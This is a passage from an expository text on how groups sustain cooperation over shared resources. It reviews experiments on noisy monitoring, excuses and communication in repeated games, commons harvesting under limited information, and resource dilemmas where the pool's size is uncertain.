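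Graduated sanctions also use a member's history. Suppose an honest crew has a 10% chance each season of being wrongly recorded as overfishing, independently of earlier seasons. The chance of this error occurring in three given seasons in a row is 0.1%, whereas a crew that overfishes every season will get three bad records in a row if its overfishing is always detected. A community that reserves its heaviest penalty for the third bad record in a row will therefore almost never impose it on an honest crew.

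The first two offences still need small penalties. Without them, a crew could overfish for two seasons, comply for one and start again, with only a 10% chance that a false record in the third season would bring the heavy penalty. The method also depends on errors being independent. If the harbour's scale always overstates one boat's catch, that boat will get three bad records in a row even if its crew fishes honestly.

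## Talking when actions are observed with noise

A contributor with a false record could save everyone the cost of punishment by explaining the mistake. But a free rider could offer the same explanation, so the others have to decide whether to believe it. Several experiments on this problem use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. As in the public goods game, defecting pays more in the current round, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

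### How people play without talking

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009, *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*) had 240 students at Ohio State University play a repeated game in which two players chose whether to cooperate. Each game had a 90% chance of continuing after every round. After each round, both players saw the same number instead of each other's moves. The number averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, with a random error that moved it up or down.

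The table gives the standard deviation of that error and the share of the possible gains that players achieved. The share is 0% if nobody ever cooperates and 100% if everybody always does.

| Standard deviation of the error | Gains achieved | Highest gains in theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 100% |
| 1.4 | 77% | 95% |
| 5.7 | 70% | 49% |
| 14.1 | 47% | 0% |
| No number shown | 27% | 0% |

Payoffs fell as the record became noisier, though less steeply than the theory predicts for players who both follow the same rule. At the second-highest noise level, people did better than the theoretical maximum. Some of their cooperation probably depended little on future rounds, because people who met a new partner every round still achieved 42% of the gains.

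In theory, the best rule is to cooperate until the number falls below a threshold and then defect forever. The participants were more forgiving. At most noise levels, their play fits a rule of cooperating whenever the latest number was high enough, so one high number restored cooperation.

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied implementation errors. Its 384 participants at Harvard played games that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. A cooperator paid a cost to give the partner a larger benefit. In most sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew when their own move had been reversed, but for their partner they saw only the resulting move, not whether it had been reversed.

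At that error rate, two people who always mean to cooperate have only a 12% chance of getting through eight rounds without a slip. The experiment measured two ways of coping with this:

- Leniency: how often a player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection.
- Forgiveness: how often a player who had responded to a defection by defecting went back to cooperating in the next round.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
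|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(The paper gives two different figures for leniency at the lowest ratio.)

Many participants said afterwards that they had assumed a first defection was an error. Errors at the lower rate did not reduce cooperation, because people became more lenient and forgiving.

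Leniency also increased earnings when the benefit-to-cost ratio was 4. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how each strategy would fare against the mix of strategies that people used. At that ratio, a player who defects only after two defections in a row would earn 29.7 points, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for permanent retaliation after one defection, and 21.0 for constant defection. Win-stay lose-shift, which recovers from a single mistake, would earn only 25.4, and the analysis found no sign that anyone used it. At a ratio of 1.5, where no equilibrium supports cooperation, constant defection earned the most.

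Lenient players risk being exploited, because a partner could defect every other round without provoking someone who retaliates only after two defections in a row. Hardly anyone in the experiment tried this.

People may be less patient when they have to work out their partner's move from their own earnings. In Evans and Sesmero (2022), *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the computer carried out every move as intended but added a random amount to each player's payoff. In the paper's numerical example, a cooperator earns between 24 and 72 if the partner cooperates and between −11 and 37 if the partner defects. A payoff from 24 to 37 could therefore result from either move, and a cooperator whose partner cooperates gets a payoff in that range 27% of the time. Noise lowered cooperation in this experiment, and players turned to constant defection or permanent retaliation.

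### Saying what one meant to do

In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) added messages to the Harvard game. Their 312 participants in Nottingham faced the same 1/8 error rate, with a benefit of 1.5 or 2 times the cost. In half the sessions, each player had to send one of two messages with every move, stating which move they had chosen. The partner saw the message next to the actual move. The messages were free and always arrived correctly.

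| Benefit ÷ cost | First-round cooperation, no messages | First-round cooperation, messages | Overall cooperation, no messages | Overall cooperation, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 60% | 33% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 28% | 25% | 21% |

Messages clearly raised cooperation at the higher ratio. At the lower ratio they did not help, and there is only weak evidence that they reduced cooperation. The fall in the first round is only marginally significant (p = 0.063), and the overall fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.313).

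Most messages were true, with 78% matching the sender's intention at the higher ratio and 68% at the lower one. Nearly all the lies came from people who defected and said they had chosen to cooperate. Defectors admitted defecting about 60% of the time at both ratios, but less than half the time when they defected for the first time in a game. More than 90% of participants lied at least once, though most lied in no more than 30% of rounds.

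A player who defects but claims to have chosen cooperation is in effect saying that the defection was an accident. The table shows how often the partner cooperated in the next round, depending on what the player had done in the last two rounds.

| Last two rounds | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected and claimed an accident | 52% | 31% |
| Cooperated, then defected and admitted it | 29% | 14% |
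| Defected and claimed an accident both times | 16% | 7% |

After a cooperative round, an excuse roughly doubled the chance that the partner would keep cooperating. A second excuse in a row had very little effect.

### Why excuses are cheap, and what keeps them credible

Sending an excuse does not lower a player's payoff, and the partner cannot check whether it is true. If partners accepted every excuse, a player could defect in every round, claim each time that it was an accident, and keep benefiting from their cooperation. Everyone would have reason to do the same, and excuses would soon stop telling partners whether a defection was accidental.

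Many people in Nottingham did abuse it. When a defection came with a claim of an accident, the claim was true only 24% of the time at the higher ratio and 8% at the lower one. These figures are so low because an honest player needs an excuse only after a slip, while a liar needs one almost every time. At the higher ratio, players honestly said they were cooperating in 44% of moves and falsely said so in about 22%. The computer turned one in eight of the honest moves into a defection, and let seven in eight of the liars' defections stand:

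- honest excuses: 44% × 1/8 = 5.5% of moves
- false excuses: 22% × 7/8 = 19.3% of moves

By this calculation about 22% of excuses are honest, close to the 24% that Arechar and colleagues observed.

A partner's history makes an excuse easier to judge. Suppose two thirds of players always mean to cooperate, one third always defect, and all of them say every time that they chose to cooperate. An excuse in the first round then has a 22% chance of being honest. The chance is 67% after a cooperative round and 4% after another excuse. The participants' reactions followed the same pattern. Excuses can therefore stay useful as long as people accept them only from partners who rarely make them.

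A liar also gives up future cooperation, which matters more when cooperation is worth more. At the higher ratio, people who usually opened with honest cooperation earned 0.95 units per round, compared with 0.85 for everyone else. At the lower ratio, people who usually opened with a lie earned 0.43, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. Honesty was therefore less common at the lower ratio.

Players who always defected earned more at both ratios if they lied about it, yet most of them admitted it. Arechar and colleagues suggest that people may find lying unpleasant, but also that these players may not have learned that lying earned more.

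Arechar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rand and others in which players saw their partner's true intention as well as the actual move. Most players ignored the move and responded only to the intention, and cooperation rose even in the game with the lower ratio. Knowing the partner's intention can therefore help in that game, and messages failed there probably because too many were false.

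### Talking once or before every round

The Nottingham players could send only one of two fixed messages. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let people write whatever they liked. Their 458 participants in Konstanz each played seven games with different partners, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Players saw a signal of their partner's move, which was wrong 10% of the time. A player who cooperated earned 30 points if the signal showed cooperation and nothing if it showed defection, even when the signal was wrong.

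The experiment compared three levels of information:

- Accurate view: players saw each other's true moves as well as the signals.
- Noisy public record: both players saw both signals, but not the partner's true move.
- Private view: each player saw only the signal about the partner, and did not know what the partner had seen.

At each level, some pairs could not talk, some chatted for two minutes before the first round, and some also chatted for 40 seconds before every later round.

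A single chat was enough to get cooperation started. In the last three games, more than 90% of people who could talk cooperated in the first round, compared with 28% to 43% of those who could not. Across all seven games, one chat raised average cooperation by 53 percentage points with an accurate view, 39 with a noisy public record and 44 with a private view.

Under noise, however, the effect of a single chat wore off. The table shows how many percentage points cooperation fell by over eleven rounds.

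| Information | One chat, all games | Chat every round, all games | One chat, last three games | Chat every round, last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate view | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Noisy public record | 31 | 8 | 36 | 13 |
| Private view | 35 | less than 1 | 36 | 12 |

Across all seven games, the difference between one chat and repeated chat is highly significant for both kinds of noise. The evidence is weaker in the last three games (p = 0.18 for the public record and 0.08 for the private view), but average cooperation is still significantly higher with repeated chat. Dvorak and Fehrler's published version (2024) likewise concludes that repeated communication is important for maintaining cooperation under noise.

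The effect of a single chat fades because the chat produces an incomplete plan. In almost every pair, someone proposed that both cooperate, but people rarely discussed what to do after a bad signal. When two people cooperate, the chance that at least one signal is wrong is 19% in each round and 65% over five rounds. Most pairs in a long game would therefore soon face a situation their agreement did not cover. When players see each other's actions accurately, a false signal still costs somebody money but gives no reason to doubt what anyone did.

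After the first bad signal, pairs who could keep talking made much less small talk and told each other more about their signals and payoffs. They also expressed more disappointment and accused each other of cheating more often, but seldom threatened punishment. Dvorak and Fehrler conclude that sharing information and expressing disappointment were enough to restore trust in most pairs.

Players also became more lenient and forgiving when they could talk. In the last three games with a private view, people who had cooperated and then received a bad signal cooperated again 43% of the time if they could not talk, 59% after one chat and 73% with repeated chat. After defecting and receiving a bad signal, they cooperated 4%, 7% and 37% of the time. One chat did almost nothing to help pairs recover once cooperation had broken down, whereas repeated chat gave them a chance to agree to cooperate again.

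Excuses were much more reliable in Konstanz than in Nottingham. When Konstanz players claimed to have cooperated after their move produced a bad signal, the claim was true 84% of the time with a public record and 75% with a private view. Nearly everyone in these groups was cooperating, so a larger share of the bad signals were false alarms. Defectors in Konstanz could also say nothing, whereas those in Nottingham had to lie or admit defecting.

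### Private signals and the temptation to renegotiate

Repeated talk also helps when each player sees something different. In the earlier example, Ben's private misreading put him and Ann permanently out of step. If Ben had told her what he saw, they could have cleared up the misunderstanding or at least punished and forgiven at the same time. Theorists have shown that such reports can support cooperation by turning private signals into a shared history.

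The reports have to be honest, but players have a reason to invent a bad signal if they gain from punishing their partner, and to hide one if they lose by it. In the theoretical solution, punishment leaves the person who reports the signal no better or worse off, so they gain nothing by lying. The Konstanz participants made no such arrangements, yet 96% of the signals they reported were true. But they mentioned only 45% of the bad signals they received.

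Some theories of renegotiation predict that repeated chat will reduce cooperation, because players who talk before every round can agree to skip a punishment. Laukkanen's salmon agreement has the same weakness. In Konstanz, repeated chat instead increased cooperation, perhaps because the players had never relied much on threats.

It is harder to tell which part of the conversation mattered. Friendly remarks and small talk were associated with more cooperation in the first round, but people chose what to write, so those who wrote friendly messages may have been more cooperative anyway. The content of later chats had little measurable connection with what people did next.

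Real cartels also seem to need regular conversation. Dvorak and Fehrler cite Genesove and Mullin's study of American sugar refiners, who met every week to interpret their agreement, adapt it and decide whether anyone had cheated.

### When the message itself goes wrong

In the Nottingham and Konstanz experiments, noise affected moves or signals about moves, but every message arrived as written, so noise in the messages themselves is a separate problem. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* mentions an experiment by Cason and Khan (1999) in which people who learned of one another's contributions late contributed about as much as people who learned of them at once. That delay affected information about moves, however, and a delayed excuse could do more damage.

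Suppose Ann defects by mistake, and her explanation reaches Ben one round late. Ben has already retaliated, so Ann has to recognize his defection as a response to her mistake. If she treats it as a new offence, they may end up taking turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would.

When messages can be garbled, an excuse may arrive as a confession. If one message in ten in the Nottingham game arrived with its meaning reversed, and people otherwise behaved as they did at the higher ratio, an honest player whose excuse was garbled after a cooperative round would have a 29% chance of keeping the partner's cooperation instead of 52%. The partner would have little reason to suspect a mistake, because only about 2% of apparent confessions would come from players who had meant to cooperate. Liars would also gain a second excuse, because they could blame a confession on the garbling.

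If a message is lost, the receiver can't tell whether the sender stayed silent on purpose. This matters most in a group where people normally explain their mistakes, because silence then suggests that the player defected deliberately. A lost proposal for a fresh start can also leave one player cooperating alone.

Noise in messages is still easier to correct than noise in moves, because a player can repeat a message but cannot take back a move. If each copy of a message has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, a receiver who gets three copies and believes the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. However, repetition does not prevent a player from sending a false excuse.

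Communication may also raise cooperation less when people are restricted in what they can say. Arechar and colleagues describe a ten-round public goods experiment by Bochet and others (2006) in which chat rooms raised contributions almost as much as talking face to face, while exchanging numbers through a computer had no effect. The Nottingham and Konstanz experiments also suggest that restrictions matter. Fixed messages raised overall cooperation by at most 11 percentage points in Nottingham, while free chat raised it by at least 39 in Konstanz, although the two experiments also differed in their payoffs, error rates and the timing of the messages.

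### From two players to a fishery

All of the experiments described in detail here had two players and payoffs that stayed the same from round to round. With only one other player, anyone who received a bad signal knew whom to ask about it. Members of a larger group who see only the total catch don't know whom to ask, and everyone can deny responsibility.

Even if the group can identify each member's move, a larger group has more errors to explain. An excuse that satisfies one member may not satisfy the others, and any of them can start retaliating.

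Believing a lie also does more harm when the resource can run down, because the other crews may still be worse off several seasons later for having been lenient.

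## Harvesting with a limited view of the resource and of others

Groups can benefit from talking even when they cannot tell who broke an agreement. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied this with a common-pool resource in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, comparing agreements alone, fines alone and agreements backed by fines. Ostrom (1998) gives figures from this series of experiments in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*.

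In each round, eight players divided their tokens between a safe market, which paid 5 cents per token, and a common pool, which paid less per token the more the group put in. The group earned most with 36 tokens in the pool, but in the Nash equilibrium each player put in 8, or 64 in all. Since the return fell in a straight line, the group's gain over the safe market was proportional to

X × (72 − X)

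where X is the number of tokens in the pool. The gain is largest at 36 and disappears at 72. At 64 it is about 40% of the maximum.

The table shows the share of the maximum that groups achieved. Each player had either 10 or 25 tokens, which does not change the equilibrium.

| What players could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Invest only | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before every round | close to 100% | 62% |
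| Fine one another | – | 39%, but no improvement after costs |
| Talk once, then fine one another | – | 85%, or 69% after costs |
| Agree on their own plan and fines | – | 93% |

When players could not communicate, those with 10 tokens did about as badly as the equilibrium predicts, and those with 25 would have earned slightly more by leaving the pool alone. As a rule of thumb, many put more tokens into the pool after a round in which it had paid over 5 cents and fewer after other rounds, so use of the pool repeatedly rose and fell.

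When players could talk, they still learned only the group's total after each round, so they could see that somebody had broken the agreement, but not who. They scolded the unknown offender at the next meeting ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon") instead of using the collective punishment that the fishery models rely on, and the scolding was often enough. Players with 10 tokens exceeded the agreed amount in only 19 of 368 decisions, or 5%. With 25 tokens, which made cheating more tempting, the rate was 13%.

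Fines alone worked poorly, although players could now see what each of the others had done. They fined each other so often that the cost used up the gains, and a few who had been fined retaliated against people they suspected of fining them. *Covenants before the swords*, an experiment with unequal players, found that groups used far fewer sanctions if they talked first, and that groups that started with punishment were less likely to reach an agreement later.

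The 93% in the last row covers only the four of six groups that adopted an agreement. The other two averaged 56% and broke their plans in 42% of decisions. Groups that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the agreement may not account for the whole difference.

### A field that regrows

*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports on an experiment by Janssen, Holahan, Lee and Ostrom in which people harvested from a shared on-screen pool in real time. The pool started afresh every round, so nobody could ruin it permanently. As the headline indicates, talking helped more than penalties did.

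Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, used the same kind of game to vary how much players could see. Five students shared a grid of 29 by 29 cells, a quarter of which held tokens at the start. Each student steered a marker around the grid for four minutes and earned 2 cents for every token collected. In every second, an empty cell refilled with a probability of

1% × (number of neighbouring cells with a token) / 8

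An empty cell surrounded by eight tokens has a 45% chance of refilling within a minute if its neighbours stay full. With one token next to it the chance is 7%, and with none it is zero. A group that strips the field at the start therefore gets only the original 210 tokens and has nothing to harvest for the remaining time. The estimated maximum harvest in the 2010 experiment was about 665 tokens, which a group can approach only by letting the field fill up first.

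Some groups saw the whole field, all the other players and everyone's running total. In the other groups, each player saw only what lay within six cells, at most about 13% of the field, and the rest of the screen was black. Every group played six periods and could chat for four minutes before each of the first three or each of the last three. Janssen reports 115 participants in 23 groups, but the analysis covers 22 groups, with four to seven groups in each of the four treatments.

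### Slower to collapse, slower to recover

The next table gives the average number of tokens a group collected per period, calculated from the regression in Janssen's paper.

| Situation | View | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talk so far | full | 293 | 287 | 281 |
| No talk so far | limited | 306 | 276 | 246 |
| Talk before each period | full | 411 | 463 | 515 |
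| Talk before each period | limited | 416 | 436 | 456 |
| After talk has ended | full | 392 | 385 | 379 |
| After talk has ended | limited | 404 | 374 | 345 |

When they could not communicate, groups with a limited view emptied the field more slowly in the first period and collected more tokens than groups with a full view, but the evidence for this is weak. A direct comparison of first-period harvests gives p = 0.08, and the regression shows no significant overall advantage for a limited view. Harvests in the limited-view groups then fell by about 30 tokens per period, while the decline in the full-view groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

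Janssen attributes the early advantage to conditional cooperation, meaning that most people hold back as long as they believe others do. Suppose four of the five players are willing to hold back and the fifth starts stripping a corner. With a full view, all four see the bare patch and the fifth player's rising total, and they start racing to collect tokens too. With a limited view, only players near that corner notice. The others keep leaving tokens to multiply, so the field lasts longer.

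The same tendency can explain the later decline. By the second period everyone has seen the field run out, and a player who expects the worst will hold back again only after seeing others do so, but the black screen hides their restraint as well as their greed. Earlier experiments that Janssen cites fit this account. Details about everyone's actions usually lowered cooperation by exposing free riders, while information about other people's willingness to cooperate raised it.

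This account has gaps. Janssen did not measure which participants were conditional cooperators. The black screen hid tokens as well as people, so players may have harvested more slowly at first simply because they had to search. But searching would not explain why their results then got worse.

### Promises that nobody can check

Janssen expected talk to work equally well whether groups had a full or limited view, reasoning that talk mainly creates a sense of belonging or lets people commit themselves. In the first period with talk, the two kinds of group did not differ significantly (p = 0.34). But groups with a full view then improved by about 52 tokens per period, compared with only 20 for groups with a limited view.

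Groups with a limited view made the same sorts of rules as the other groups but kept to them less well. Both kinds of group agreed to leave isolated tokens alone, to divide the field into four corners and a centre, or to wait at the start while the tokens multiplied. Most also agreed to grab everything in the last 30 seconds, since any tokens left would be worthless to them.

Janssen observed this directly by counting the tokens around each one a player took. Players who could see nobody and knew that nobody could see them took tokens with fewer neighbours, especially in the periods with communication. They may have been tempted because nobody was watching, but players chose where to go, so those who ended up alone may already have been less inclined to follow the rules, or may have wandered into a sparser part of the field.

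After the groups could no longer talk, those with a full view kept harvesting about as carefully as before, while those with a limited view gradually stopped doing so. The statistical support for this contrast is poor. Janssen takes a p-value of 0.05 to mean that two harvesting patterns are alike and a p-value of 0.19 to mean that they differ, which reverses the usual reading. Only four groups had a full view and talked first, so a few unusually good groups could account for much of the lasting benefit.

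### When talking costs harvesting time

Real resource users have to give up working time to attend a meeting. Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014), in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, added 22 groups that could chat only during the harvest, so anyone who stopped to type was not collecting tokens. When players had a limited view, their messages reached only players within six cells of them.

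Under these conditions, groups wrote 7 to 11 messages per period instead of 45 to 54. Among groups that began without chat, chatting still raised harvests, but significantly less than free chat did. The researchers conclude that making chat costly did more harm than limiting the view. They ran the new groups two years after the old ones, so differences between the two sets of students could have contributed to the results.

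Across all 44 groups in the analysis, a limited view had no significant effect of its own, which makes the small first-period advantage in the 2013 experiment look more doubtful. However, the benefit of free talk seemed to fade sooner with a limited view. Groups that had talked freely with a full view later collected about 129 tokens more per period than groups that had not yet talked. With a limited view, the difference was 25 tokens, which could easily be due to chance. Yet in a direct comparison, the drop in harvests when talk ended did not differ significantly between the conditions.

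The amount of costly chat did not predict a group's success. The group that improved most sent only 14 messages in three periods and raised its average harvest from 325 to 524 tokens. Its members told one another to stop, wait and share within 40 seconds of first being able to chat, and by the last period one of them needed to write only "same plan". Another group sent 55 messages and improved by 9%. Groups that did badly often had plenty of time to chat because they had already emptied the field.

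Janssen and colleagues suggest that a message may be more convincing when the sender stops harvesting to write it. The sacrifice was small, though, since people who wrote while tokens remained did not earn significantly less than those who kept quiet.

### Hunters who report their own catch

Users who cannot watch one another can publicly report their own harvests. *Environmental Uncertainty and Self-monitoring in the Commons* (Marrocoli, Gatiso and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 150 men, most of whom hunted wild animals for meat, in ten villages in the Republic of Congo.

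Groups of five played ten rounds, each representing a year. In each round, every player privately divided twelve months between hunting and farming, which always paid 10 CFA francs a month. For each month of hunting, he drew a marble from a sack of 100, of which 80 were red at the start. A red marble was a kill worth 50 francs, and a black one was worth nothing. The researchers replaced each kill with a black marble, then added new animals according to how many were left.

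On average, a month of hunting pays better than a month of farming as long as more than 20 marbles are red. The population grows fastest at 50 animals, when it gains 10 a year, or two per hunter. At that level a hunter needs about four months to make two kills, so the group could keep the population steady if each man hunted for a third of the year. At the end, each player received 10 francs for every surviving animal.

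Nobody told the players how many animals remained or how many the others had killed, so they could judge these numbers only from their own luck in the draw. In one version they could not talk, and in another they had two minutes to talk between rounds. In the third they could also place red and black counters on a public board to show their kills and failures. Reporting was voluntary, and the researchers made sure every player understood he could lie.

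| Version | Animals left at the end | Average earnings (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| No talk | 14.7 | 2,119 |
| Talk | 19.6 | 2,247 |
| Talk and public board | 31.6 | 2,563 |

Without the board, the population ended at or below 20, the level at which hunting pays no better than farming. Gordon's model predicts the same for a fishery open to all. Talk alone did not significantly reduce hunting. With the board, the odds that a player would spend a month hunting rather than farming were about 35% lower than without talk. The paper reports 43%, but this is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. The differences in earnings are less certain, because the version of the game had no significant overall effect on earnings.

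Every player used the board, and 81.4% of the reports were accurate. Players understated their catch in 12% of cases and overstated it in 6.6%, so some of the errors were probably honest mistakes. Marrocoli and colleagues noticed only one player who deliberately deceived the others. He hunted heavily, reported little and urged everyone else to cut back. He earned 3,250 francs, more than anyone else in the experiment.

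The board may have worked by giving players a better idea of how many animals were left, by reassuring them about one another, or by making them face what they were doing. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it did not test the board without talk. Being watched by outsiders might also matter. In a separate test in one village, people gave 40% of a sum of money to an anonymous neighbour when a white researcher was present, and 9% when only local assistants were. The researcher therefore stayed away from the hunting game.

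Marrocoli and colleagues contrast their result with Janssen's, in which seeing more of the other participants sped up the first harvest. That happened only when Janssen's groups could not talk. When they could, a fuller view helped them, as the board helped the hunters.

The hunters' limited information may also explain why talk alone achieved so little in Congo. Ostrom's players learned the group's total after every round, so they could tell at once if somebody had broken a promise. The hunters did not learn their group's total, and they almost never told one another how many animals they had caught. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in many other ways, including the participants and the payoffs.

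### Rules that are easy to watch

Outside the laboratory, users can choose rules that suit what they are able to see. A limit on how much each person takes is hard to check on open water or in a large forest, but anyone can see whether a person is in the wrong place or there on the wrong day. Ostrom's Nobel lecture reports that researchers found 112 different rules on harvesting in case studies of shared resources, and that these usually specified where, when or how people could harvest. Janssen gives three examples:

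- In Maine, lobster fishers have permanent spots within a bay, and everyone there knows who fishes where. A fisher who finds somebody else's pot in the wrong place can challenge its owner.
- In many irrigation systems, each farmer may open a gate only at a set time. A farmer who gets no water during that time knows that somebody else is taking it.
- In some Alpine villages, people cut an agreed number of trees together on a fixed date, divide the timber into roughly equal stacks and assign the stacks by lot. Anyone who cuts on another day is breaking the rule.

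The fishing spots at Alanya work the same way as the lobster grounds. Where no such rule is practical, as with boats that fish alone on the open sea, some fisheries put an official observer on every vessel.

A rule that outsiders impose and seldom check can limit harvesting less than letting people talk to each other. The Nobel lecture describes an experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) with forest users in ten Colombian villages. In five villages, people could talk face to face. In the other five, a regulation limited each person's harvest to the level that was best for the group. The chance of inspection was 1 in 16 per round, and nobody else learned of any penalty. The people under the regulation harvested more than those who could only talk.

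Janssen's students mostly did not adapt their rules to what they could see. In a few groups with a limited view, however, players gathered in the middle of the screen at the start of a period so that everyone could check that the others were waiting. The students had only three short periods to work out and test an agreement, while many lobster fishers and Alpine villagers have had generations. A rule may also allow too much harvesting even when everyone can see that it is being kept. For example, a village can agree on a cutting day without knowing how many trees it can cut without depleting the forest.

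## Taking from a pool of unknown size

Farmers who pump from a coastal aquifer can ruin it by taking too much, because salt water seeps in once the water table falls below a certain level. They may not know where that level is, even if they can read one another's meters.

In *Equilibrium solutions for resource dilemmas*, Rapoport and Suleiman (1992) reduced this problem to a single-round game. Each of n users privately requests an amount from a shared pool. The pool can have any size from a to b, all equally likely, and the users know a and b but not the actual size. If the requests add up to no more than the pool holds, everyone receives what they asked for. Otherwise nobody receives anything.

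Suppose one user requests r, and all the requests together come to R, somewhere between a and b. The pool is then large enough with probability (b − R)/(b − a). Asking for one more unit has two effects on the user's expected payoff:

- a gain of one unit if the pool is large enough, worth (b − R)/(b − a)
- an extra chance of 1/(b − a) of losing the r units already requested, which costs r/(b − a)

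The user does best when the two are equal, so r = b − R. If all users request the same amount, R = nr, which gives

total request = nb/(n + 1)

If this comes to less than a, the users request a in total, because the pool always holds that much.

Each user ignores what the others would lose if the total request were too high. A group that maximized its joint payoff would count everyone's loss and request a total of b/2, or a if that is larger. The table compares the two cases for five users and an average pool of 500.

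| Pool | Equilibrium request | Chance of success | Expected harvest | Best request for the group | Chance of success | Expected harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 500 | 500 | 100% | 500 | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| 250 to 750 | 625 | 25% | 156 | 375 | 75% | 281 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 833 | 17% | 139 | 500 | 50% | 250 |

The users in this calculation have no bias and know that the average pool is 500 in every row, yet they request more when the range is wider because each extra unit is less risky. One more unit has a 1 in 500 chance of breaking a pool of 250 to 750, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a pool of 0 to 1,000.

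The group's best request also rises, from 375 to 500. Larger requests in a single round therefore don't by themselves show selfishness, as Botelho, Dinar and colleagues (2012) point out in *Time and Uncertainty in Resource Dilemmas*.

A little uncertainty instead reduces how much users request. Up to a range of about 91 (roughly 455 to 545), the five users together request only the amount that is certain to be there, which shrinks as the range widens. Their total falls from 500 to about 455 before it starts to rise. It returns to 500 when the pool lies between 400 and 600, but by then it exceeds the pool half of the time.

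### What people request

People in experiments also request more from uncertain pools. *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2018) describes a 1990 experiment by Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman with groups of five, an average pool of 500 and the three ranges in the table. As the range widened, total requests rose. Participants expected the others to request more and guessed that the pool was larger, although its average had not changed.

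That overestimate adds to the effect of the incentives. If a pool holds between 250 and 750 but its five users believe it holds between 300 and 800, they request a total of 667 instead of 625, and their chance of success falls from 25% to 17%.

In *Common Pool Resource Dilemmas Under Uncertainty*, Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1995) returned to the game with narrower ranges of possible pool sizes. According to Mantilla, they used ranges of 10, 70, 200, 380 and 560, for which the theory predicts total requests of 495, 465, 500, 575 and 650 from five users. Participants reacted less to the range than predicted, and only 31 of 60 showed the expected pattern of requests falling and then rising as the range widened.

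The reason people overestimate is unclear. They may misread a wide range, or hope for a large pool may bias their estimates. Gustafsson and colleagues favoured the second explanation, wishful thinking, in two 1999 studies. In one of them, people who saw fifteen sample pools one after another requested more than people who saw all fifteen at once, perhaps because imperfect memory makes wishful thinking easier.

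Others may use the uncertainty as an excuse for taking more than an equal share. In a 2006 experiment by de Kwaadsteniet and colleagues, people whom a separate test had classed as competitive or individualistic requested more when the pool's size was uncertain, but those classed as cooperative or altruistic did not. Mantilla gives weight to both wishful thinking and selfishness, and both could be present at once.

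### When one failure ends the game

Users who will need the pool again next year have more to lose, so Botelho and colleagues let groups of six play for up to ten rounds. The computer drew a new pool size each round, from 150 to 850 tokens for some groups and from 270 to 730 for others. If the requests exceeded the pool, nobody earned anything that round and the game ended. The players were 114 students at the University of California, Riverside, who each played 30 games for money.

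Let V be what a user expects to earn in the remaining rounds. A user who breaks the pool now loses r + V instead of only r, so the equilibrium condition becomes r + V = b − R, and each user requests

(b − V)/(n + 1)

Future rounds make users more careful only if they expect to earn something in them. In equilibrium they expect very little, because everyone expects the others to break the pool soon. With a pool of 150 to 850 tokens, a user expects to earn only 31 tokens in the whole game. The total request is 702 in the first round, only slightly below the 729 in the last.

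The same users could earn 250 tokens each by always requesting, together, the 150 that are certain to be there. The best plan, worth slightly more at 274 tokens each, is for the group to take 150 in each of the first seven rounds and gamble in the last three, when there is less left to lose.

| | Pool of 150 to 850 | Pool of 270 to 730 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium request in round 1 | 702 | 588 |
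| Best request in round 1 | 150 | 270 |
| Average actual request in round 1 | 597 | 483 |
| Games that ended in round 1 | 55% | 46% |
| Median length of a game | 1 round | 2 rounds |
| Games that reached round 10 | 1 of 300 | 7 of 270 |

No group kept to the safe amount, and games did not last longer with practice. Over multiple rounds, too, wider uncertainty made people ask for more when they should have asked for less. The best first-round request is 150 with the wider range and 270 with the narrower one.

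Botelho and colleagues conclude that the narrower range improved behaviour by more than the equilibrium predicts, because the risk of ruin fell by 12 to 17 percentage points and the predicted fall was 10. Part of the extra reduction may come from the width of the range itself. In both versions, the average first-round request was about 105 tokens below the equilibrium. Requesting 105 tokens less lowers the risk by 23 percentage points when the range is 460 tokens wide, but by only 15 when it is 700 wide, so the groups with the narrower range need not have been more cooperative.

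Still, two of the nine groups with the narrower range played closer to the best plan than to the equilibrium, while none of the ten groups with the wider range did. Restraint is also easier to maintain when the range is narrow. If everyone could count on the others to take the safe amount in all ten rounds, a user in the first round with the narrower range would gain practically nothing by asking for more than the safe 45. With the wider range, a user would do best to ask for 250 instead of the safe 25, which raises expected earnings from 250 to about 322. Such trust is fragile even with the narrower range, because users in the last round have no future earnings to protect.

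### A pool that refills if users leave half

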